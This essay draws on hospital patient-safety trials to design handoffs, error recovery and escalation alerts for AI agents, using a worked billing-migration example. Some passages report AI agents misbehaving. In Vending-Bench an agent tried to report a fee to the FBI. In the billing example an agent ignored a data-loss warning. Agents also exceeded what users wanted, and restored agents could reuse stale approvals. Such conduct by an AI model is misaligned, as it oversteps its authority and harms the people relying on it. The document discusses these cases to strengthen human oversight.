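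### Shorter shifts for junior doctors

Shorter shifts reduce fatigue but require more frequent handoffs. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for first-year doctors in two intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, while on the new one doctors worked no more than about 16 hours in a row. Observers followed the doctors day and night, and two physicians who did not know the schedule rated each suspected error. The doctors made 26% fewer serious errors on the new schedule, and their serious diagnostic errors fell by more than 80%, but the rate of preventable harm to patients did not change significantly.

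Sixteen years later, a trial with the same lead author found the opposite. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) had six American children's intensive-care units use each schedule for eight months, in random order. Doctors on the shorter shifts slept almost four hours more per week and did better on tests of alertness, but their rate of serious errors was 53% higher after statistical adjustment.

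| | 2004 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, long shifts | 136.0 | 79.0 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, shorter shifts | 100.1 | 97.1 |
| Staffing on shorter shifts | A fourth doctor joined each team of three | Patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |
| Handoffs on shorter shifts | A sign-out template and an hour of overlap, supervised by a senior doctor | Each unit's existing routine |

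Workload fits the pattern of errors in the 2020 trial better than handoffs do. Evening handoffs increased in all six units, but errors rose in three, stayed about the same in two and fell sharply in one. The three units that got worse had started with the most patients per doctor, and the one that improved had started with the fewest. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, says that one unit had four or five patients per doctor and another had ten even before the change.

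The workload explanation is still provisional. Shorter shifts were associated with 53% more errors before Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for patients per doctor, and with 46% fewer after they adjusted for it as a continuous number. When they sorted the same numbers into thirds instead, shorter shifts were associated with 32% more errors. An estimate that changes direction depending on how the numbers are grouped is weak evidence, and six units are too few to separate workload from everything else that differed between them.

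Two larger trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, compared the standard limits on working hours with flexible rules that let hospitals keep longer shifts. Neither found that flexible hours led to more deaths. The trials didn't specify how hospitals should organise the shorter shifts, so each result averages over good and bad arrangements. First-year surgical trainees also spend little time operating, so their fatigue would be hard to detect in surgical complications. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a review of this research, finds that the effect on the doctors also varies. In one randomised trial, emergency physicians showed impaired thinking after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night. In other trials, doctors on shorter shifts were no less tired than their colleagues.

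The trials suggest that shorter shifts help when the hospital also pays for extra staff and protects the handoffs, and may do harm when it does neither. An agent's harness can add workers more easily than a hospital can, because it can start another session at any time, but it can still overload the one agent tracking all the sessions. If a firm splits a migration into 20 short sessions and has one coordinating agent read every report, the coordinator's context fills up instead of the workers'.

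### How a long record affects an agent

Agents don't get tired, so the case for replacing a session depends on how its context affects its accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but most of the loss was in consistency, as the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled.

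Two variations on the experiment are more useful for deciding when to hand off. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message in a new conversation, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself had lost very little. When the researchers instead repeated all the pieces at the end of the long conversation, the models recovered only part of the loss. The models had the same information both times, but the second time they could also see their own earlier answers. Models often committed to an answer before they had all the facts and then built on it. The paper advises users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect what they have said so far and start a new conversation with it.

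This is a best case for a fresh session, because the new message contained everything that mattered, and a handoff note written by the session that went wrong would not. The models were also older, and the tasks were short compared with a 100-step run. The running-total experiments showed that later thinking models resist some of the effect of their own earlier mistakes, so the gain from a fresh start has probably shrunk.

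A nearly full context is a common trigger for compaction or a new session, but it may be a poor signal of trouble. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model failed in some runs, and the failures showed no clear relation to when the context filled up. In the best-known case, an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived because it was due. When it couldn't find the stock, it decided that the business had failed, and it later tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Checking the stock when the delivery was due would have corrected the agent's belief that it had arrived, whereas a handoff at 80% of the context limit would not have.

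A fixed limit on steps has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues, in their study of artificially lengthened tasks, point out that a simulated robot can handle single movements reliably and fail completely on a sequence of three, while web agents can still cope with a similar number of steps. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal worker would need. By this measure, buying headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes. An agent that has taken 50 actions on the purchase is stuck on a short task, and a harness that compares the steps used with the steps expected can detect this long before the context is full.

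Some failures would happen no matter how often an agent handed off its work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent deleted a database's backup before it had finished transferring the data. A fresh session with the same plan would have done the same. They class the deletion as a planning error, a type of error that occurs in short tasks as well as long ones.

When a context does need clearing, the harness can compact it or start a new session, and there is little direct evidence on which works better. Either can lose a rule or a clue. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat memory as a property of the whole system, so long-term memory depends on what the harness saves between sessions rather than on the size of the model's context window. On that view, what the harness carries across matters more than whether it compacts or starts a new session. The practical difference is timing,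 since compaction may happen in the middle of a script, whereas a firm can schedule a new session for a point where the work is finished and tested.

### One agent or several

Dividing a task among a team of agents creates more handoffs, because each brief and each report hands work from one agent to another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, and gave the teams and single agents comparable amounts of computing so that a team could not outperform a single agent simply by doing more work.

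The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at once, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each action depended on the ones before it, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The agents used part of their budget on messages to each other, and none of them saw the whole sequence. Teams also tended to add little, or to do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task alone. Current models pass that mark on many more tasks than the models in the study did. The threshold may also have moved, so it's a reason to try a single agent first, but not a fixed limit.

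The study also estimated that agents working separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These figures are better read as a ranking than as ratios of failure rates, since a team can't fail 17 times as often as an agent that fails half of its tasks. They suggest that a coordinator that looks at the work before combining it stops many of the errors that would otherwise get through, but they don't show that a coordinator makes a team more accurate than one agent.

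In the billing run, the work of making the field map and writing the conversion scripts is best done by the same person or agent. A decision about one field can affect the meaning of another, and whoever writes the scripts needs to know why the fields were mapped that way. Marking thousands of free-text notes as refunds or charges is better suited to a team because no note depends on any other.

### A rule for the billing run

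The choice comes down to four numbers. Let n be the number of steps until the next natural stopping point, a_stay the error rate per step if the present session continues, and a_new the rate for a new session. Let q be the chance that the handoff loses something that spoils the work. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the stage, handing off is better when

(1 − q) × (1 − a_new)^n > (1 − a_stay)^n

When all the rates are small, this is roughly

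n × (a_stay − a_new) > q

The left side is the number of mistakes the new session would avoid, and the right side is the loss caused by the handoff. A handoff is therefore hard to justify when little work remains or when the current session is still working as well as a new one would.

Suppose the first session has finished the field map at step 30, and the conversion will take another 30 steps. Assume that its cluttered context has raised its error rate to 1.5% per step, that a new session would have an error rate of 1%, and that a good note has a 5% chance (q) of losing something vital. The conversion is completed without a mistake 64% of the time if the first session continues, and 70% of the time if it hands off. Handing off is better when more than about 10 steps remain. With 30 steps left, it is better as long as q is below about 14%.

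The table applies the rule to other points in the run. Its error rates and handoff losses are all assumptions, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Situation | Steps left in the stage | Error rate if the session stays → with a new one | Chance that the handoff spoils the work | Success if it stays | Success after a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30, map finished, context cluttered | 30 | 1.5% → 1% | 5% | 64% | 70% |
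| Step 45, scripts half written | 15 | 1.5% → 1% | 15% | 80% | 73% |
| Step 45, context full of uncorrected errors | 15 | 5% → 1% | 15% | 46% | 73% |
| Step 60, specialist available for the whole load | 30 | 1% → 0.5% | 5% | 74% | 82% |
| Step 60, specialist needed for five steps only | 5 | 1% → 0.5% | 5% | 95% | 93% |

The second row shows why the ends of stages are usually the best places to hand off. Halfway through the scripts, much of the session's information is not yet in any file, so the assumed loss is three times as high. Waiting until step 60 to replace the session is better, even though its context is no cleaner then than in the first row.

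Uncorrected errors change that, as the third row shows. The harness needs some sign of them, such as a test that keeps failing, the same command repeated with small changes, or a contradiction that the agent has acknowledged but not resolved. The new session should then start from the last work that passed a check. If it starts from a note written by the session that went wrong, it may inherit the errors, and the table's 1% error rate would be far too low.

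Handing off to a specialist, such as a person or a model trained on databases, is worthwhile for a long stretch of work but often not for a short one. If the agent has only a short question, it should ask the specialist and keep the job. For example, it can ask the billing clerk what R means and continue the field map itself, with the refund from step 8 still in its context.

The first row is the least certain because it depends on how much a cluttered context raises the error rate. If the rate rose only to 1.1%, a handoff would take about 51 steps to break even, and the first session should continue into the conversion. The firm could get a rough estimate of the effect by saving the agent's state at step 30 and running copies from it on test data, half with the full context and half with only the note. Until then, the main reason to hand off at step 30 is the chance to test a finished map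 before anyone uses it, which the firm can do without changing sessions.

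## Recovering from errors and calling for help

At step 44, a script warned that it was discarding a field with 3,112 entries. The billing run was still easy to recover at that point because the old records were intact, the new system was empty, and a clerk could have explained what the letter R meant. The agent cited the note and carried on without asking.

Surgeons use the term "failure to rescue" when a patient develops a complication after an operation, staff respond too late or not at all, and the patient dies of something staff might have treated.

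### How much rescue matters

Between 2005 and 2007, 84,730 patients had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals that reported their results to the American College of Surgeons. In the fifth of hospitals with the lowest death rates, 3.5% of patients died, compared with 6.9% in the fifth with the highest. Complications were about equally common in both groups, at 26.9% in the low-mortality hospitals and 24.6% in the high-mortality ones. But after a major complication, 12.5% of patients died in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% in the high-mortality ones.

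Major complications were slightly more common in the most dangerous hospitals (18.2% of patients) than in the safest (16.2%), and about 3.9% of all patients in the most dangerous hospitals died after one. Matching the safest hospitals' rate of major complications would have lowered that figure to 3.5%, while matching their ability to rescue patients instead would have lowered it to 2.3%.

Hospitals also differ in how often they fail to stop one complication from leading to another, which *Hospital-level variation in secondary complications after surgery* (2016) calls "failure to arrest complications". Among patients whose first complication was pneumonia, 10.4% died in the fifth of hospitals where second complications were most common, and 6.2% died in the comparison hospitals.

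### Emergency teams that nobody called

Many hospitals have a rapid-response team of intensive-care staff whom a ward nurse can call before a patient's heart stops. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), the MERIT investigators randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to continue as before. Nurses could call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse fell below 40 or rose above 140, or if they were seriously worried about the patient.

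Emergency calls were almost three times as common in the hospitals with the new teams, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care was similar, at 5.3 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.9 without. One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. The teams had seen only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell during the trial in the two groups combined, which made any benefit of the teams harder to detect.

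A later analysis of the same trial, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009), provides weak evidence that calling early prevents cardiac arrests. For every 10% increase in the share of calls that were early, there were 2 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. But the analysis defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so a hospital with fewer arrests for any reason would tend to have a larger share of early calls.

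With an early-warning score, the decision to call for help depends less on a nurse's judgement. Staff give points for abnormal breathing, blood pressure, temperature and other signs, and a high total triggers a response. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies of the score that English hospitals use. Across 11 of them, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score, but they had little certainty in this result because 17 of the 20 studies were uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed.

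Scores that predict clinical deterioration miss many patients and raise many false alarms. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common scores often detect fewer than a quarter of the events they should predict. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which staff had to examine 7.1 patients for each real deterioration with simple scores, and 4.9 with statistical models.

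Who sees the warning probably matters as well. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial of 19,116 patients in which accurate alerts went to a nurse manager but didn't change outcomes. In Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues' *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), every nurse and doctor on the patient's team saw the warning. CONCERN infers how worried nurses are from how often and when they record observations, then shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list without interrupting anyone. The trial randomised 74 hospital units and covered 60,893 stays. Patients on units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of death and a 25% higher risk of an unplanned move to intensive care.

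More moves to intensive care could mean the system worked, because staff were acting sooner. But the analysis stopped following patients at their first serious event, so it didn't count the death of someone who first moved to intensive care and then died there. Some of the 36% reduction in deaths may therefore be due to deaths that weren't counted.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a more recent trial in general wards, where 2,906 of 35,627 admissions triggered an alert and staff reassessed or treated only 48% of those patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among the patients who got a response as among those who didn't. But the trial didn't assign the response at random, and a patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded would presumably have counted as having had no response.

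An agent's harness should call for help when the run meets criteria that a program can test. An agent that calls only when it judges that something is wrong has the same weakness as the wards in MERIT, and many agents never detect their first mistake.

### The six parts of a recovery

A full recovery has six parts, and an agent can fail at any of them.

| Part | What has to happen | In the billing run, from step 44 |
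|---|---|---|
| Notice | Something shows that the work may be wrong | The script warns about the discarded field |
| Stop | The agent stops building on the suspect work | The harness halts the conversion |
| Find the false belief | Somebody traces the problem to the statement that caused it | "The R field is unused", from step 17 |
| Remove it | Somebody corrects every copy of the statement | The field map, the handoff note and the scripts |
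| Undo outside effects | Somebody reverses what the error changed beyond the agent's own memory | Delete the converted files |
| Resume | The agent continues from sound work | A fresh session converts the records with the corrected map |

If each part succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole recovery would succeed only 53% of the time. The earlier checkpoint calculations assumed a 90% repair rate, which would require each part to succeed more than 98% of the time.

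Agents often replan after the second part and skip the third. A planner usually works from the same record that misled it, so it looks for another way to reach the goal while still relying on the false belief. The agents that Wang and colleagues audited typically did this, and only four of their responses removed any of the error. In 14 runs, an agent asked for verification or expressed doubt, but nobody acted on it.

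It is better to prompt a stuck agent to list the statements its plan depends on, give the source of each, and check any without a source against the files or records. In the billing run, "The R field is unused" would have been near the top of the list.

The fourth part is hard because a false belief spreads. In 85 of the 95 failed runs, the error had reached at least two kinds of places, typically moving from an agent's plan into a message to another agent and then into an action. If only the field map had been corrected at step 44, the field would still have been marked unused in a note, and an agent might have changed the map back in the next session.

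In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often an agent recovers without help. They ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of simulated tasks and had GPT-5.6 Terra judge every step.

| | Both sets | BFCL-v3 (using software tools over several turns) | τ²-Bench (serving customers under company rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 84% | 79% | 96% |
| Wrong steps that the agent later corrected | 19% | 19% | 17% |
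| Runs with errors in which it corrected them all | 14% | 18% | 3% |

The agent corrected individual errors about equally often on both sets, but it made more errors on τ²-Bench, so it seldom corrected all of them there. These rates are based on a judge model's assessments. Larger models probably recover more often.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, a user asked for a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The limit had to be set in dollars, but the agent set it to 20,000 in the same step in which it requested the conversion. When the conversion returned $2,857.14, the agent noticed the mismatch and corrected the limit. This error was easy to recover from because the right figure was already in the record and a new limit replaced the old one. If somebody had spent $10,000 between the two steps, resetting the limit would not have recovered the money.

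### What a saved state restores

Returning an agent to a saved state erases everything it has learned since, including the evidence that something went wrong. A second attempt may avoid a mistake caused by bad luck, but the agent is likely to repeat one that came from the brief or the plan, as it would have in most of the runs that Wang and colleagues audited. A restored agent therefore needs new information, such as the billing clerk's explanation of R.

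Li and Cai used this idea to train agents. ReflectPO first looks for places where attempts at the same task diverged and ended differently, or where one attempt returned to a situation it had already been in. It restores the simulated environment at that point and adds a hint from a stronger model about what to reconsider. The agent then continues, and training rewards or penalises its new actions according to

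credit = (score of the new attempt − score of the original attempt) / σ

where σ is a measure of how much scores vary and the credit can't go above 1 or below −1. Training removes the hint before the model learns from the attempt, so that the model learns to recover without one.

The average score on the two sets rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for Reinforce++, a standard training method. But the share of wrong steps that the agent corrected was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, and the share of runs with errors in which it corrected every error was only 2.7 points higher. The agent probably improved its score mostly by making fewer errors, so a firm can't yet count on training to replace recovery procedures.

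ReflectPO's method of finding repetition would also work well as a rule for stopping stalled runs. It ignores details that change every time, such as timestamps and random identifiers, then checks whether the same sequence of actions and results has occurred before. Wang and colleagues judged a stall rule to be the most direct remedy in 14 of their 95 runs. Such a rule would not have helped the billing run, which moved steadily towards the wrong result.

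Returning the agent to an earlier step also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Suppose the new billing system emails customers as soon as the agent loads their accounts. At step 75, the harness finds a fault and returns the agent to step 60. The agent now has no record of loading the accounts, so it loads them again and the customers get a second email. If loading the accounts triggered payments instead of emails, the firm would pay twice.

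Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a unique label, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that the method can fail with agents because the model writes the request afresh each time. A label based on the wording "Refund for order 51" won't match one based on "Order 51, refund". The harness can instead build the label from facts the agent doesn't write, such as the account number and the stage of the migration.

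*ACRFence* (2026) describes a more general safeguard. It keeps a log of every irreversible action outside the agent's saved state. After a restore, a model compares each new request with the log and the system responds in one of three ways:

1. If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent receives the old response and nothing happens a second time.
2. If the request differs in something important, such as the recipient of a payment, the system blocks it and shows the agent the log. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the run.
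3. If the request uses a permission that has already been used up, the system tells the agent before it tries.

The third case matters for approvals. If the billing manager approves the deletion and the harness then returns the agent to an earlier step, the agent's saved state may still contain the approval, even though the manager gave it for different data. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) calls this kind of fault "Authority Resurrection". It also describes another system, Crab, which returns stored responses to restored agents so that they don't repeat completed actions.

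A model that judges whether two requests have the same purpose can mistake a new request for a repeat, or a repeat for a new request. If a firm owes a supplier two equal payments, the model could treat the second as a repeat, so that it is never sent even though the agent receives a message that it was. A label from the harness is therefore safer wherever the firm can define one.

Some effects can't be reversed, only offset by a further action, such as a refund or a corrected bill, which engineers call compensation. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues audited provide no evidence on how well agents do this, because none of the runs changed a system the agent shared with others. Until there is better evidence, a person should choose the compensation and the agent should carry it out.

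### When people stop reading alerts

People learn to ignore a harness that asks for help too often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of the warnings that doctors see when they prescribe a drug, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Nanji et al. (2014) examined overrides in outpatient care and judged about half of them appropriate. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed 20 warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

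Agents that ask permission before each action create the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. But if one request in 100 deserved a refusal, someone who approved everything unread would still be right 99% of the time, and the approval rate would not show that they weren't reading.

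Users seem less likely to approve each step as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving routine actions, which is probably a better use of their attention as long as they are watching when the agent does something irreversible.

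Anthropic responded by having a model screen actions and block only the risky ones. In its tests, the screen blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Screening should interrupt people far less than asking for approval before every action, but a person still needs to approve a deletion with no backup.

### Graded alerts in Nairobi's clinics

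Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, spent more than a year working out when an AI system should interrupt a clinician. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The second version read the notes of every visit as the clinician wrote them and showed one of three colours. Green meant no concern, yellow marked advice the clinician could open or ignore, and red marked a warning the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

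*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda adjusted the warnings. At first, gaps in a patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so Penda relaxed that rule. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert because a diagnosis depends on them. Penda also tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when they finished each part of the notes.

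Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. For diagnostic errors, that is about one fewer visit with an error in every 18. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could have been due to chance.

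Good alerts alone weren't enough. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the warnings than for those whose warnings the system recorded but didn't display. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month, so these measures may not explain all of the improvement.

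OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and the reviewers judged written notes, which the tool may have improved more than the care itself. A later randomised trial in the same network, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes in 9,691 patients over 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Notes from clinicians with the tool again recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

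Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why clinicians seldom followed the advice fully. Still, Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician credited AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant who would otherwise have gone home.

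A firm could track its own "left in red" rate, the share of red alerts after which nobody changed the work. A high rate would mean either that the alerts are poor or that people are ignoring good ones, and the firm could find out which by reading a sample of the alerts, as the experts did in Nairobi.

### Passing problems up a hierarchy

In a hospital, nurses handle most problems themselves and call a doctor about some, and the doctor consults a specialist about a few. Yubin Kim and colleagues copied this arrangement in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a system of AI agents that assesses safety risks in medical cases. A router sends each case to a tier of agents based on the case's complexity, and that tier can pass the case up if its assessment is uncertain or indicates a serious risk.

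The system outperformed other single-agent and multi-agent methods on four of five medical safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most, and the system worked better when the strongest models were in the lower tiers. Hospitals usually do the opposite, with the most junior staff seeing patients first. When human clinicians gave feedback in a small additional study, triage accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. The benchmarks consist of individual cases, so they don't show how such a hierarchy would perform over a run of 100 steps.

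The lowest tier seems to matter so much because the next tier can solve only the problems that reach it. If the lowest tier escalates 30% of real problems, the share for which MERIT's teams got a call, and the next tier solves 90% of those, then 27% of problems get solved. Making the next tier perfect would raise that to only 30%, while having the lowest tier escalate 60% would double it to 54%.

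Tiers of agents built on similar models are also likely to miss some of the same problems. In the billing run, a second model would have been no better than the first at interpreting R, so the next tier should be someone who knows the old system.

### Triggers and alert limits for the billing run

Interrupting a person is worthwhile if the expected saving is larger than the cost of the interruption:

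p × h × L > C

The harness should ask a person for help when p is above C / (h × L), where p is the chance that the problem is real, h is the chance that the person deals with a real problem properly, L is the work saved by dealing with it now, and C is how much of the person's time the interruption takes. The table assumes that C is 5 minutes and h is 80%.

| Event | Work saved by asking now | Ask if the chance of a real problem is above |
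|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a script in an unusual way | 10 minutes | 63% |
| A script discards a field that has entries | 10 hours | 1% |
| The agent is about to delete the only old copy | 1,000 hours | 0.01% |

The harness should almost never ask about the first, and should always ask about the other two. Too many alerts would change these thresholds. If people were so tired of requests that they handled only 10% of real problems properly, the threshold for a discarded field would rise from 1% to about 8%, and some warnings would no longer be worth sending.

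The firm should therefore set a limit on alerts before the run. If the billing department can spare half an hour, it can deal with six requests of 5 minutes each. The checklist already uses two of these, for the meaning of the dropped fields and for approval of the deletion. That leaves four for surprises, and at most two of those should be false alarms. If F is the number of false alarms the firm can accept, n the number of steps and k the number of triggers the harness tests at each step, the highest acceptable false alarm rate per test is

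f = F / (n × k)

With five triggers and 100 steps, this is 2 / 500, or 0.4%. A program that looks for discarded fields can achieve that rate. A judge model that flags half of all sound work is far above it, so its flags should go on a list for the next checkpoint.

| Trigger | Colour | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| A script discards a field that has entries | Red | Stops the conversion and asks the billing clerk |
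| Balances in the two systems differ | Red | Stops the run and reports the accounts affected |
| The agent tries to delete records or contact anyone outside the firm | Red | Blocks the action until a named person approves |
| The same actions and results occur three times | Yellow, then red | Has a fresh session check the plan's assumptions, and asks a person if the loop returns |
| A stage takes twice the expected number of steps | Yellow | Adds it to the list for the next checkpoint |
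| None of these | Green | Records the step and asks nobody |

If the run uses up its six requests early, the harness should pause it and ask someone to review it as a whole. Six separate surprises by step 50 probably share a cause, such as a poor brief, and a person who answers the requests one at a time may miss it.

A red alert should include the information a person needs to answer it. At step 44, the harness could write: "The conversion will discard the R field, which has 3,112 entries. Here are three of them. What does R mean?" A request to approve the script would be easier to approve without checking. The alert should also name someone to answer it and a second person in case the first is away. The conversion should wait until one of them answers.

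How much the firm can undo depends on when somebody notices.

| When somebody notices | What the firm has to do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Step 44, during conversion | Correct the map, note and scripts, and convert again | Nothing |
| Step 75, during loading | Also remove the loaded records from the new system | Any emails or bills the new system has already sent |
| After step 100 | Work out from bank statements which entries were refunds, then correct the bills and repay customers | The loss of the old records, and some of the customers' trust |

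In the last case, the agent can still match bank statements to accounts and draft the corrected bills. But the firm should first stop the new system from sending more bills, because any it sends while the agent is working may also need correcting.

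## Testing whether an intervention works

The billing firm's next migration, with the checklist, handoff note and alerts in place, will probably go better than the last. That would be weak evidence that they work, because the migration might have gone better than the last one anyway. Two campaigns against the same hospital infection, one in Michigan and one in England, show how easily a safety programme can get credit for an improvement that was already under way.

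### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care staff often give drugs through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood. In 2004, intensive-care units in the Keystone project, nearly all of them in Michigan, adopted five practices to prevent these infections: washing hands, using sterile gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as an insertion site, and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Staff worked from a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped an item.

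Pronovost, Needham and colleagues reported results from 103 ICUs in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006). The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days per quarter, so at a true rate of 1.4, about half of such units would record no infections in a given quarter by chance. The median of zero therefore doesn't show that the typical unit had eliminated infections.

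The study had no comparison group, and 48 of the units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they started the programme immediately. Nobody observed whether staff followed the five practices. Pronovost and colleagues still thought the effect was real because units started at different times, rates kept falling, and there was no similar fall outside Michigan. The adjusted fall was 85% in the 53 units with continuous records, compared with 66% overall.

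England's version, Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 units, which joined in four groups, one after another. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, give the main results for adults. The first group started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and by the end the rate across all the units was 1.48. A simple before-and-after study would have credited the programme with a 60% reduction. But each later group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after joining, so units that were still waiting had improved just as fast. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate too. (In the I-PASS study, by contrast, the injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed.)

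Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. The government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and staff in 11 of the 17 units said the programme had changed little. Only two units consistently used the checklist while inserting catheters, as the programme intended. The programme did transform one unit, where staff discovered that their infection rate was far higher than they had believed. *Generalisability and Cost-Impact of Antibiotic-Impregnated Central Venous Catheters* also found a long-running improvement in children's units, where bloodstream infections fell steadily from 2003 to 2012.

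These results don't show that clean skin and sterile drapes are ineffective, since English hospitals had largely adopted them through other means. Keystone probably had an effect, because a later randomised trial in other hospitals found that those using the programme improved faster than the background trend. But we don't know how much of the original fall it caused.

### Why programmes look better than they are

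Agent performance has background trends as well. If a firm introduces a checklist in the same month that its provider releases a better model, a comparison with the previous month will include the model's improvement in the checklist's apparent effect.

Regression to the mean is a separate problem that arises when people select bad results and measure again. Suppose a firm has 90 tasks, of which its agent always completes 30, never completes 30, and completes the other 30 half the time. In one round, about 45 tasks fail. The firm adds a new check and reruns only those 45. Even if the check does nothing, seven or eight of them will now succeed. The same number of tasks that succeeded the first time would have failed on a rerun, but the firm didn't rerun them. Keystone was less exposed to this problem than a programme that recruits only hospitals with poor results, because its units had 85%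 of Michigan's intensive-care beds.

When a programme has many parts, people can also overlook the one that made it work. Keystone became famous for its checklist, but it also got hospitals to buy chlorhexidine. Before the project, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after a letter to their chief executives, 84% stocked it. *Recipes for checklists and bundles* (Chopra and Shojania, 2012) points out that chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape on their own reduce infections by about as much as the whole programme did. A hospital that copied the checklist but kept its old antiseptic might therefore have missed the most important part.

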